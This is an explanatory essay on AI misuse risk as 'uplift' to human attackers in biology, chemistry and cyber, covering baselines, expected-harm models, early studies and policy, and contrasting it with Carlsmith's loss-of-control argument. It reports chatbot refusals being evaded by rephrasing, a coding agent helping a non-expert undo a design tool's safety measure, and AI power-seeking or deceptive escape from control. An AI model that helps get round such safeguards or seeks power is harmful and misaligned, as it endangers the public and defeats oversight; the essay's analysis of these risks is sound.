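# AI misuse risk as help to human attackers, without assuming general intelligence

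## What an uplift argument claims

Most public discussion of how artificial intelligence (AI) might contribute to biological, chemical and cyber attacks follows one line of reasoning. A person already intends to do harm. An AI system gives that person an ability they lacked, such as the know-how to make a laboratory procedure work or the skill to find a flaw in software, and the attack becomes more likely to succeed or does more damage. Researchers call the increase in the person's ability *uplift* and the resulting harm *misuse*, because a person intends it and the AI system is the instrument. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. Some critics think the danger is exaggerated, and others think the argument overlooks what more general systems could do.

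The argument does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Skill in a single field is enough if that field is useful to attackers, as virology and software security are.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI system and what the same person can do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) provides beyond conventional tools. The baseline is therefore what the person could do with a search engine, manuals and ordinary software.

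A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so experiments compare similar groups of people. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people working with the AI system divided by the performance of people working without it. A value of 1 means the system made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. They also want a third test, in which the AI system does the task alone. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether the person contributed to the result or merely passed on the system's answer.

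This definition rules out much of what often passes for evidence. A chatbot that prints a dangerous passage from a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who could have found the textbook. In the usual "red-team" exercise, testers try to get harmful output from a model and stop when it appears. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that such exercises rarely include people who attempt the same thing with a web search. High scores on a biology exam have the same weakness, because they measure what the model can do, not what its user can do.

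The ratio U is infinite when the unaided person has no chance of success, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is a sensible precaution, but the flag doesn't show the size of the increase, because U is infinite whether the chance rises from zero to one in a million or from zero to one in two.

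Unlike uplift arguments, arguments in which a generally intelligent system is itself the threat need no human attacker. In these arguments, the system acts in ways that its developers and users did not want and cannot readily stop, which the field calls loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts risks by intent and by who acts, and classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional, with humans as the actors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one set of safeguards against a malicious user and another against a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. The two kinds of risk also differ in how they can be measured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk when attackers have no language models and then estimates what the models add, but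 notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Evidence about one argument can therefore be irrelevant to the other. For example, a trial in which novices learn nothing useful from a chatbot is evidence against uplift to novices, but has no bearing on whether a far more capable system would stay under human control.

### The choice of baseline

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early study, used the internet as it then stood as its baseline. The company's policy now uses a fixed date. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets one for biology and chemistry based on how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021, the year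 before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the same year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date and applies it more narrowly. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote gives "only" the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would have otherwise. The policy's threshold for existing weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training, does not specify a year.

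The choice between these dates matters because the same model will generally show more uplift against the tools of 2021 than against the chatbots of 2023, since in the later comparison the unaided person already has a chatbot. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. An experimenter in 2026 cannot give a control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now return AI-written answers and most volunteers have used chatbots for years. Evaluators applying a policy with a fixed baseline must therefore rely to some extent on judgement about conditions they can no longer test.

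Developers can choose other baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, lists unaided human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. It also reports that some companies have begun to compare their models with those of competitors. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, or a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which one they meant.

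A reasonable case for the post-AI baseline is that anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would change. This is usually called *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of technologies already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If such a model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere, its release adds little risk. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because users can later remove a model's protections by training it further.

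Small uplifts can compound into a large one over successive releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the previous model. Every release then shows an uplift of 1.3 over its predecessor, which a company could fairly describe as modest. But after seven releases the novice's chance is more than six times what it was at the start, and after ten it is nearly fourteen times. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which each model looks safe by itself while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

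Competition makes this problem worse, because two companies that each take the other's latest model as the baseline can each release an equally dangerous one and report no added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a company that also counts models its competitors have not yet released may behave recklessly partly because it expects everyone else to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if, among other conditions, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

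A moving baseline is useful for judging a single release, and a fixed baseline for judging how much the danger has grown. A company that reports only the smaller number, measured against the moving baseline, shows that its release added little danger, but the world could already have been dangerous before the release.

### From uplift to expected harm

Even a well-measured uplift is not yet a measure of danger. A person who becomes ten times better at something they will never attempt adds nothing to the risk. To get from ability to harm, an analyst also has to know how many people would try and how much damage a success would do:

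expected harm = the sum, over kinds of attacker, of (number who try × chance of success × damage from a success)

"Kinds of attacker" matters because attackers differ widely. Novices are numerous and mostly fail, while experts are few and fail less often. Researchers therefore distinguish novice uplift from expert uplift, and the formula shows how the two can produce the same result. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the point.

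| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 5% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected successes with AI | 1 | 1 |
| Uplift ratio | 10 | 4 |
| Added expected successes | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The AI system makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed and the experts only four times, yet it adds similar amounts of expected harm through each group. The experts were more likely to succeed to begin with, so a smaller multiple raises each expert's chance by more. The example also assumes that every successful attack does equal damage. If an expert's attack did twice as much damage as a novice's, the experts would account for more of the added harm, 1.5 units against 0.9.

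Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that an experiment should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. In the invented case, the novices' tenfold gain would meet that threshold and the experts' fourfold gain would not, though the two matter almost equally. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

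In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) puts real estimates into a formula of this kind. The report covers one scenario, an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or a very small group. It divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. Righetti estimates that if future AI systems could coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning, the share of graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza would rise from roughly 1% to 11%, and the share of laboratory biologists from 20% to 40%.

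The biologists' gain in percentage points is twice the graduates', but there are so few biologists that they add only about 30,000 newly capable people, while the graduates add two million. The 200 million others add nearly as many as the graduates, about 1.8 million, although the share of them able to make the virus rises only from roughly 0.1% to 1%. Very few people in any of the three groups would ever want to make it. Righetti puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million among the capable biologists and a tenth of that among the graduates, and assumes that the graduates' rate would double once AI help was available. The number who try can therefore rise, because someone who would have been put off by the difficulty may make the attempt with a competent assistant.

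With these inputs, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, if nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates showed a smaller rise, from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in Righetti's own estimate, whose 90% range with AI coaching runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year and overlaps heavily with the range without it. Bioterrorist attacks have been so rare that the estimated rate of attempts rests largely on judgement, and any error in that rate changes the estimated deaths proportionally. The exercise is useful for showing where people disagree. For example, two experts who accept the same trial result can still differ tenfold about the danger if they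 differ tenfold about how many people would attempt an attack.

### Attacks as chains of steps

The chance of success in the formula combines several smaller chances, because an attacker has to complete a series of tasks and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, represent biological risk this way in a simple model they call a risk chain. Each actor has a certain amount of "power", which can stand for skill, money and equipment together. The probability of completing any one step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle, and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances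 at each step.

An attacker must succeed at every step, so a lower chance at each one greatly reduces the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice has a 50% chance at each step and an expert 90%, and that there are 200 novices for every expert. Over ten steps, the novice succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and the expert about once in three. If a thousand novices and five experts each try once, the novices produce roughly one success and the experts 1.7, so a successful attacker is more likely to be an expert. If the attack takes only three steps, the novice's chance rises to 12.5% and the expert's to 73%, and the same groups produce 125 successes and about four. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in general form. If an event occurs, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor, but as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker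 actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

An AI system that does some of the steps of an attack can make more people capable of carrying it out, as well as making existing attackers more dangerous. Small improvements at many steps can also compound. If an attack has ten steps, a 20% relative increase in the chance of success at each one multiplies the overall chance by about six.

In contrast, Sandberg and Nelson's other result is that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the overall chance of success. If an attacker has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 1% chance at the fifth, the overall chance is about 0.66%. An AI system that made the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 1%, whereas one that raised the chance at the hard step to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten. Help with the easy steps can therefore look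 impressive in a demonstration but make little difference to the outcome. Much of the dispute over biological risk is about which step is the hard one, and in particular whether it requires information, which a chatbot can supply, or *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down.

The model's curves are assumed, not fitted to data about real attackers. The model also makes the strong assumption that steps are independent, when a person who is careless at one stage will probably be careless at the next. But it still gives a good reason to distrust any inference from success at a single task to success at an attack.

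### Assistants and design tools

"AI" in these arguments refers to two kinds of software. General-purpose assistants, such as chatbots and coding agents, can help with almost any task a user describes in words. They can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or write a program. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, to predict or propose new ones. They may not be able to hold a conversation, and a person who knew no biology would usually not know how to use their output.

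Assistants and design tools affect different parts of the formula. An assistant mainly increases the number of people with a realistic chance of success, by bringing novices closer to what trained people can already do. A design tool mainly extends what trained people can do, so it could make a successful attack more damaging by enabling an agent worse than any now available. As a rough indication of how much that could matter, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year when the scenario also includes AI help in discovering new viruses with epidemic potential.

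The division was clearer when operating a design tool took specialist training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a small test in which a person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on Evo 2, a design tool that learned from genomic data. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. In a single weekend the person undid one of Evo 2's safety measures, and the agent refused none of the requests. Other researchers had already shown publicly that the measure could fail, but now a non-expert could exploit the weakness. An assistant that can run a design tool gives a novice some of an expert's abilities. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, it shortens the computational end of the chain, but the person still has to make the design in a laboratory.

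## How the argument took shape between 2018 and 2023

Well before chatbots could explain laboratory methods, researchers were warning that AI would make human attackers more capable. They had in mind systems such as drones, programs that imitate voices and software that designs drugs. By 2023 the warnings were usually about general-purpose assistants, but most writers still described the danger one field at a time.

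### A report on malicious use

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. A year later, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They wrote that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed the malicious use of AI.

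*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another's security. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and reckless competition between developers, and considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Human-level AI was also outside its main scope, though it cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought such AI more likely than not within fifty years. The report argued that there was no need to wait for human-level AI, because AI was likely to play a central part in security long before it could outperform people at everything.

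From the start, the argument was about AI helping human attackers, but only because the authors had limited the report to that subject. They left unintended harm to a separate literature on AI safety and did not compare the danger from malicious people with the danger from AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. The report is therefore not evidence that misuse is the main risk from AI.

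Brundage and colleagues predicted that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear and the typical attack would change in character. They expected existing threats to expand because a trained AI system can do some tasks more cheaply than a person can, and copies of it can do the same task many times. When labour and expertise are cheaper, more people can afford an attack, people who could already afford one can attack more often, and some targets that were not worth attacking become worth it.

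Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches someone and writes a message tailored to deceive them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each message costs $100 in labour and one recipient in twenty falls for it. The attacker breaks even only if the average victim yields $2,000, so only fairly wealthy people are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to $1, the break-even point falls to $20 and almost anyone is worth attacking. The added harm comes from more attempts rather than greater skill at deception, so an experiment that measured uplift only as success at a single task would miss it.

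Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make some people more willing to attack, since automation can hide the attacker's identity and put distance between attacker and victim. More people would then attempt attacks, even if nobody's abilities changed.

The new threats Brundage and colleagues described included things that no unaided person could do, such as steering every drone in a swarm or convincingly imitating a stranger's voice. They also included attacks on AI systems, such as altering the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Because the attacker might not be using AI at all, these attacks fall outside uplift as researchers now define it. Brundage and colleagues also expected the character of attacks to change. Attackers have usually had to choose between a few carefully tailored attempts and many crude ones, but they thought automation would weaken that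 trade-off and make attacks more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) analyzes threats to digital, physical and political security. Some of its political scenarios concern governments that use AI to watch and suppress dissenters, which makes powerful actors more powerful. In one physical security scenario, AI gives "low-skill individuals" abilities that once took great skill, with self-aiming rifles as the example. The novice with a biological weapon, who dominates later discussion, is not prominent in the report's main analysis.

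The report was also a forecast, since its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Their evidence on cyber attacks came from demonstrations by security researchers. In one, a fully automated system wrote tailored messages to Twitter users and got a high proportion of them to click on a link.

### Why a few more attackers could matter

Brundage and colleagues explained why attacks might multiply. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the conditions under which this increase would be catastrophic. He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever or removed the materials from circulation, and sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city. In reality the necessary material is very hard to produce, which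 Bostrom regards as luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting illegally, and there is no dependable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

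Bostrom says a Type-1 vulnerability exists when destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups. If each capable person has a small chance *p* of wanting to use the technology, and *N* people are capable, the chance that at least one of them will want to is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For illustration, suppose *p* is one in ten million. With 1,000 capable people the chance is 0.01%, with ten million it is 63%, and with 100 million it is above 99.99%. The risk therefore grows as more people gain access to the technology, even if nobody becomes more malicious.

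A technology that does more damage per use can be a serious threat even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks that most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same team could make a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good reason for the attention that biology receives in arguments about uplift, since a disease can spread far beyond where an attacker releases it.

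The Type-1 argument applies to any technology that puts mass destruction within reach of enough people, so it does not depend on AGI or on AI at all. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that AI will be such a technology. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's work before its journal publication. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on stronger government.

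### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

The best-known early demonstration involved a narrow tool and experienced users. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference series on how science affects arms control. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how drug-discovery AI could be misused.

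Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them using predictive models. Normally it rewarded a useful effect on the body and penalised toxicity, but for the conference they made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than VX. This was close to the company's ordinary work. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the researchers had already used the program to look for medicines that act on the same molecular target as VX.

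The exercise showed how easily someone can turn a tool for designing medicines towards harm. It did not show that the new molecules were poisonous, because the team neither made nor tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, draws this distinction and adds that the hazard lies in the ease of redirection, whether or not the particular molecules would work. That is a fair point about such tools in general. But the figure of 40,000, often the only thing people remember about the study, is a count of predictions and does not measure how many weapons anyone could build.

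Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that computational chemists could do this but objected that they had long been able to. A weapon has to be practical to produce and stable enough to use, and models that predict toxicity reveal little about either. Attackers also have little need for a new nerve agent when the old ones are lethal enough. Von Csefalvay acknowledged that an agent able to escape existing controls or detection would be attractive, but thought the models of the time did not help anyone find one.

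Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, from the institution that had co-organised the conference, reached a similar view in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022). They described the result as a wake-up call and noted that established chemical weapons are easier to make than new ones. One of them, Cédric Invernizzi, had co-authored the original study.

These objections are persuasive for chemical weapons. Urbina and colleagues sped up the design step of an attack, which an attacker using a known agent does not need. The researchers were also professionals using their own company's software, so the study does not measure what a novice could have done. The objections have less force in biology, where a new agent might spread more widely or cause more severe disease than any now available.

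### The move to chatbots

Urbina and colleagues needed to understand chemistry and programming to misuse their program. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers began to ask what someone with neither skill could do by typing questions.

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without a technical background in the life sciences had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used several chatbots, including GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest public model at the time. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how laboratories produce them, and suggested how someone without the necessary skills might get help. The chatbots refused only occasionally,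 and the groups usually got around the refusals by changing how they asked.

Soice and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The participants produced plans but never attempted laboratory work. The study had no comparison group limited to web search, and the participants could use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, which an ordinary novice would not have done.

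Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process" of reliably causing a pandemic. They also thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause one if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and they considered the other three unlikely to cause one even if released deliberately. The chatbots also missed an essential requirement for producing one of the viruses. The exercise is better understood as a reason to run controlled studies, which researchers have since done. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices on biology tasks done at a computer.

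The classroom exercise does, however, mark the change in the kind of AI system under discussion. The program in the 2022 study had one purpose, and the danger came from reversing it. The chatbots in the exercise were trained on text of every kind and could also help with a tax form or a poem. The danger was still described as biological because the participants had asked about biology.

One remedy that Soice and colleagues proposed still reflected the older way of thinking. They suggested that developers remove the most dangerous publications from the training data, and estimated that less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, would account for nearly all the risk. This treats the dangerous ability as a body of knowledge that developers can remove while leaving the rest of the model almost unchanged. Removing the papers would work well if the main danger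 were a model repeating what it had read, but less well if a model could work out the missing information from the rest of biology or look it up.

### Sandbrink's two kinds of tool

In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discussed the chemical demonstration and the classroom exercise together. Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tool" and argued that such tools would mainly increase the maximum harm an attack could cause, while language models would mainly increase the number of attackers.

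Sandbrink looked at failed biological weapons programmes to show what a language model might add. One was run by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make such weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist apparently misunderstood a basic point about one of the cult's chosen agents, which ChatGPT readily explained when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023. The same scientist also failed at a laboratory procedure with another agent despite having the relevant instructions, and Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant able to help with troubleshooting might have prevented that failure.

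Those examples don't fit the usual picture of novice uplift well. The cult's scientist had a doctorate in virology but was working with bacteria. Sandbrink also describes a scientist who worked for al-Qaeda, a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Both were trained scientists working outside their speciality, a group that is easy to miss when attackers are divided into novices and experts. A chatbot may be more useful to them than to a beginner, because they already know how to work in a laboratory and can more easily judge whether an answer makes sense.

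Sandbrink also divided tacit knowledge into types, which makes the claim that chatbots cannot teach practical skill easier to test:

- *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the hand movements needed to use a pipette well. An assistant that only talks would probably do little to replace it.
- *Weak* tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people rarely write down but could put into words. An assistant might supply it.
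- *Communal* knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. A model trained on the literature of all those fields might bring it together.

Laboratory robots could eventually reduce the need for somatic knowledge as well. Sandbrink expected that AI systems might in time do scientific work with little human input, which would help a small group avoid secretly recruiting and managing a large team. The person would still intend the harm but do far less of the work than in the classroom exercise. More people could also attempt the work because they believe AI has made it easier, whether or not it has.

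Sandbrink did not expect language models and biological design tools to remain separate. A language model could let people operate a design tool in ordinary language, or help them turn its output into a physical agent. General models might also become better at biological design than the specialised tools. A general-purpose assistant could then both enable more people to attack and make the worst attacks more harmful. Specialised tools have since multiplied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

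Sandbrink called most of these risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that compared AI systems with the internet. By then, politicians were already hearing the argument.

### The argument reaches Washington

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written the 2018 report with 25 others, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were short-term risks. Large-scale destruction by people misusing AI, particularly through biology, was a medium-term risk that might arrive in two to three years. The long-term risks included losing control of highly autonomous systems.

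Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside specialists. He said that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that could not be found on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those models, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all of it sometime between mid-2025 and mid-2026 unless developers added safeguards. His public testimony included neither the test results nor a comparison group, and he offered senators more detail only in private, so outsiders had little evidence for checking the claim.

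The forecast relied on general progress in AI more than on anything specific to biology. Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training methods. At the growth rates in the testimony, this product increases by a factor of between about six and twenty a year, which compounds to about 32 over two years at the slower rate and 8,000 over three years at the faster rate. These figures measure what goes into training, so they cannot by themselves show when a model will be able to explain a particular laboratory step. To predict that, Amodei assumed that models would become much better at science and engineering in general, and that help with weapons would follow.

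In his testimony, Amodei attributed the danger to broad ability but sorted the harms by field: biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity. He also gave a practical reason for putting human attackers first. The long-term risks were real, he said, but too abstract and distant to make policy about easily, and work on nearer risks would be good practice for them. Amodei, at least, concentrated on misuse without rejecting the more general worry. This focus appears to have suited the audience, since Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that both Democrats and Republicans at the hearing were alarmed by the possibility of a biological attack.

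Three months later President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model". President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a 2026 order takes up some of the same tasks and refers to "covered frontier models".

Under Biden's definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. Paul Scharre, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, wrote in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS that the order's term referred to general-purpose models such as GPT-4. A drug-discovery program like the one Urbina and colleagues used would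 not have met the definition.

The order still made some provision for specialised tools. Until officials set more detailed criteria, its reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it was trained mainly on biological data.

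The definition gave three examples of a serious risk, which depend on a human attacker to different degrees. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which describes novice uplift in nearly the terms researchers use. The second was enabling powerful cyber attacks by automating the search for software flaws, with no mention of how skilled the attacker was or how much of the work the attacker would do. The third was a model escaping human control through deception, which requires no attacker.

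## Why people who doubt AGI accept the misuse argument

President Biden's order grouped three dangers in one definition: non-experts getting weapons, automated cyber attacks, and a model escaping human control. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away, or that the idea makes no sense, can dismiss the third and still take the first two seriously, because they follow from fairly ordinary claims about people, skills and defences.

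### The premises of the misuse argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill stops many of them.
3. AI can supply the skill they lack.
4. Defences do not keep pace.

If all four claims are true, AI makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. Only one of them, that AI can supply the skill, is about AI, and it can be true of a model that is competent in just one dangerous field. The model needs no goals of its own. As Lingenfelter (2026) writes in *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent*, "A bad actor supplies the purpose. The model supplies leverage." Lingenfelter thinks a society waiting for evidence of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be watching for the wrong thing.

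Evidence of harmful intent is easy to find. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons decades before chatbots existed, and *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) claims more in its headline than in its text, which describes attempts to develop such weapons. Citing a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, Elgan also describes a group in Yemen that used Claude Code to work on ballistic missiles with a range of over 2,000 kilometres. Elgan takes the group to be the Houthis, an armed movement rather than a lone novice. The recent cases show that people with harmful aims turn to AI, but not that it gave them an ability they lacked.

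GZERO Media's *Can AI place bioweapons in the hands of bad actors?* (2026) combines the two premises about skill in the claim that AI could give bad actors expertise that once took years of specialised training. The reasoning is that long training keeps the number of capable people small. Science and engineering graduates far outnumber laboratory biologists, as Righetti's estimates show, so bringing even some of these graduates up to the biologists' level would greatly increase that number. Whether AI can do this is the most disputed part of the argument.

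People who worry about misuse also disagree about defences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) argues that society can control the risks if safeguards and security practices grow with the technology. According to MIT Technology Review, quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

A person could accept all four premises and still think an attack unlikely in any given year, because the premises support only the claim that AI makes one more likely. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at only about 1%, even with AI coaching. If that rate lasted, the chance over a decade would be about one in ten.

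### What a loss-of-control argument adds

The best-known premise-by-premise argument for loss of control comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Other researchers use it as a template: *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether all of the following will be true by 2070:

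1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
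4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause something like $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of 65%, the second 80% if the first was true, and the third 40% if both were true. Together, these give about a 21% chance that all three are true. He put the whole argument at about 5%, which implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the last three premises are all true if the first three are. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

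The two arguments need different things to be true:

| Requirement | Misuse | Loss of control (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|
| A person who intends mass harm | Yes | No |
| An AI system with harmful objectives of its own | No | Yes |
| An AI system that plans and acts on its plans | No | Yes |
| An AI system that understands power | No | Yes |
| High ability in some field | Yes, in a dangerous one | Yes, in tasks that bring power |
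| Failure of human defences | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent harm | No | Yes |

Many objections to the idea of losing control of AI do not apply to misuse. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that intelligence is a quantity anyone can calculate, and ridicules the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals" and exterminate humanity. Even if both objections are correct, a chatbot could still explain a laboratory technique to someone who planned to hurt people with it.

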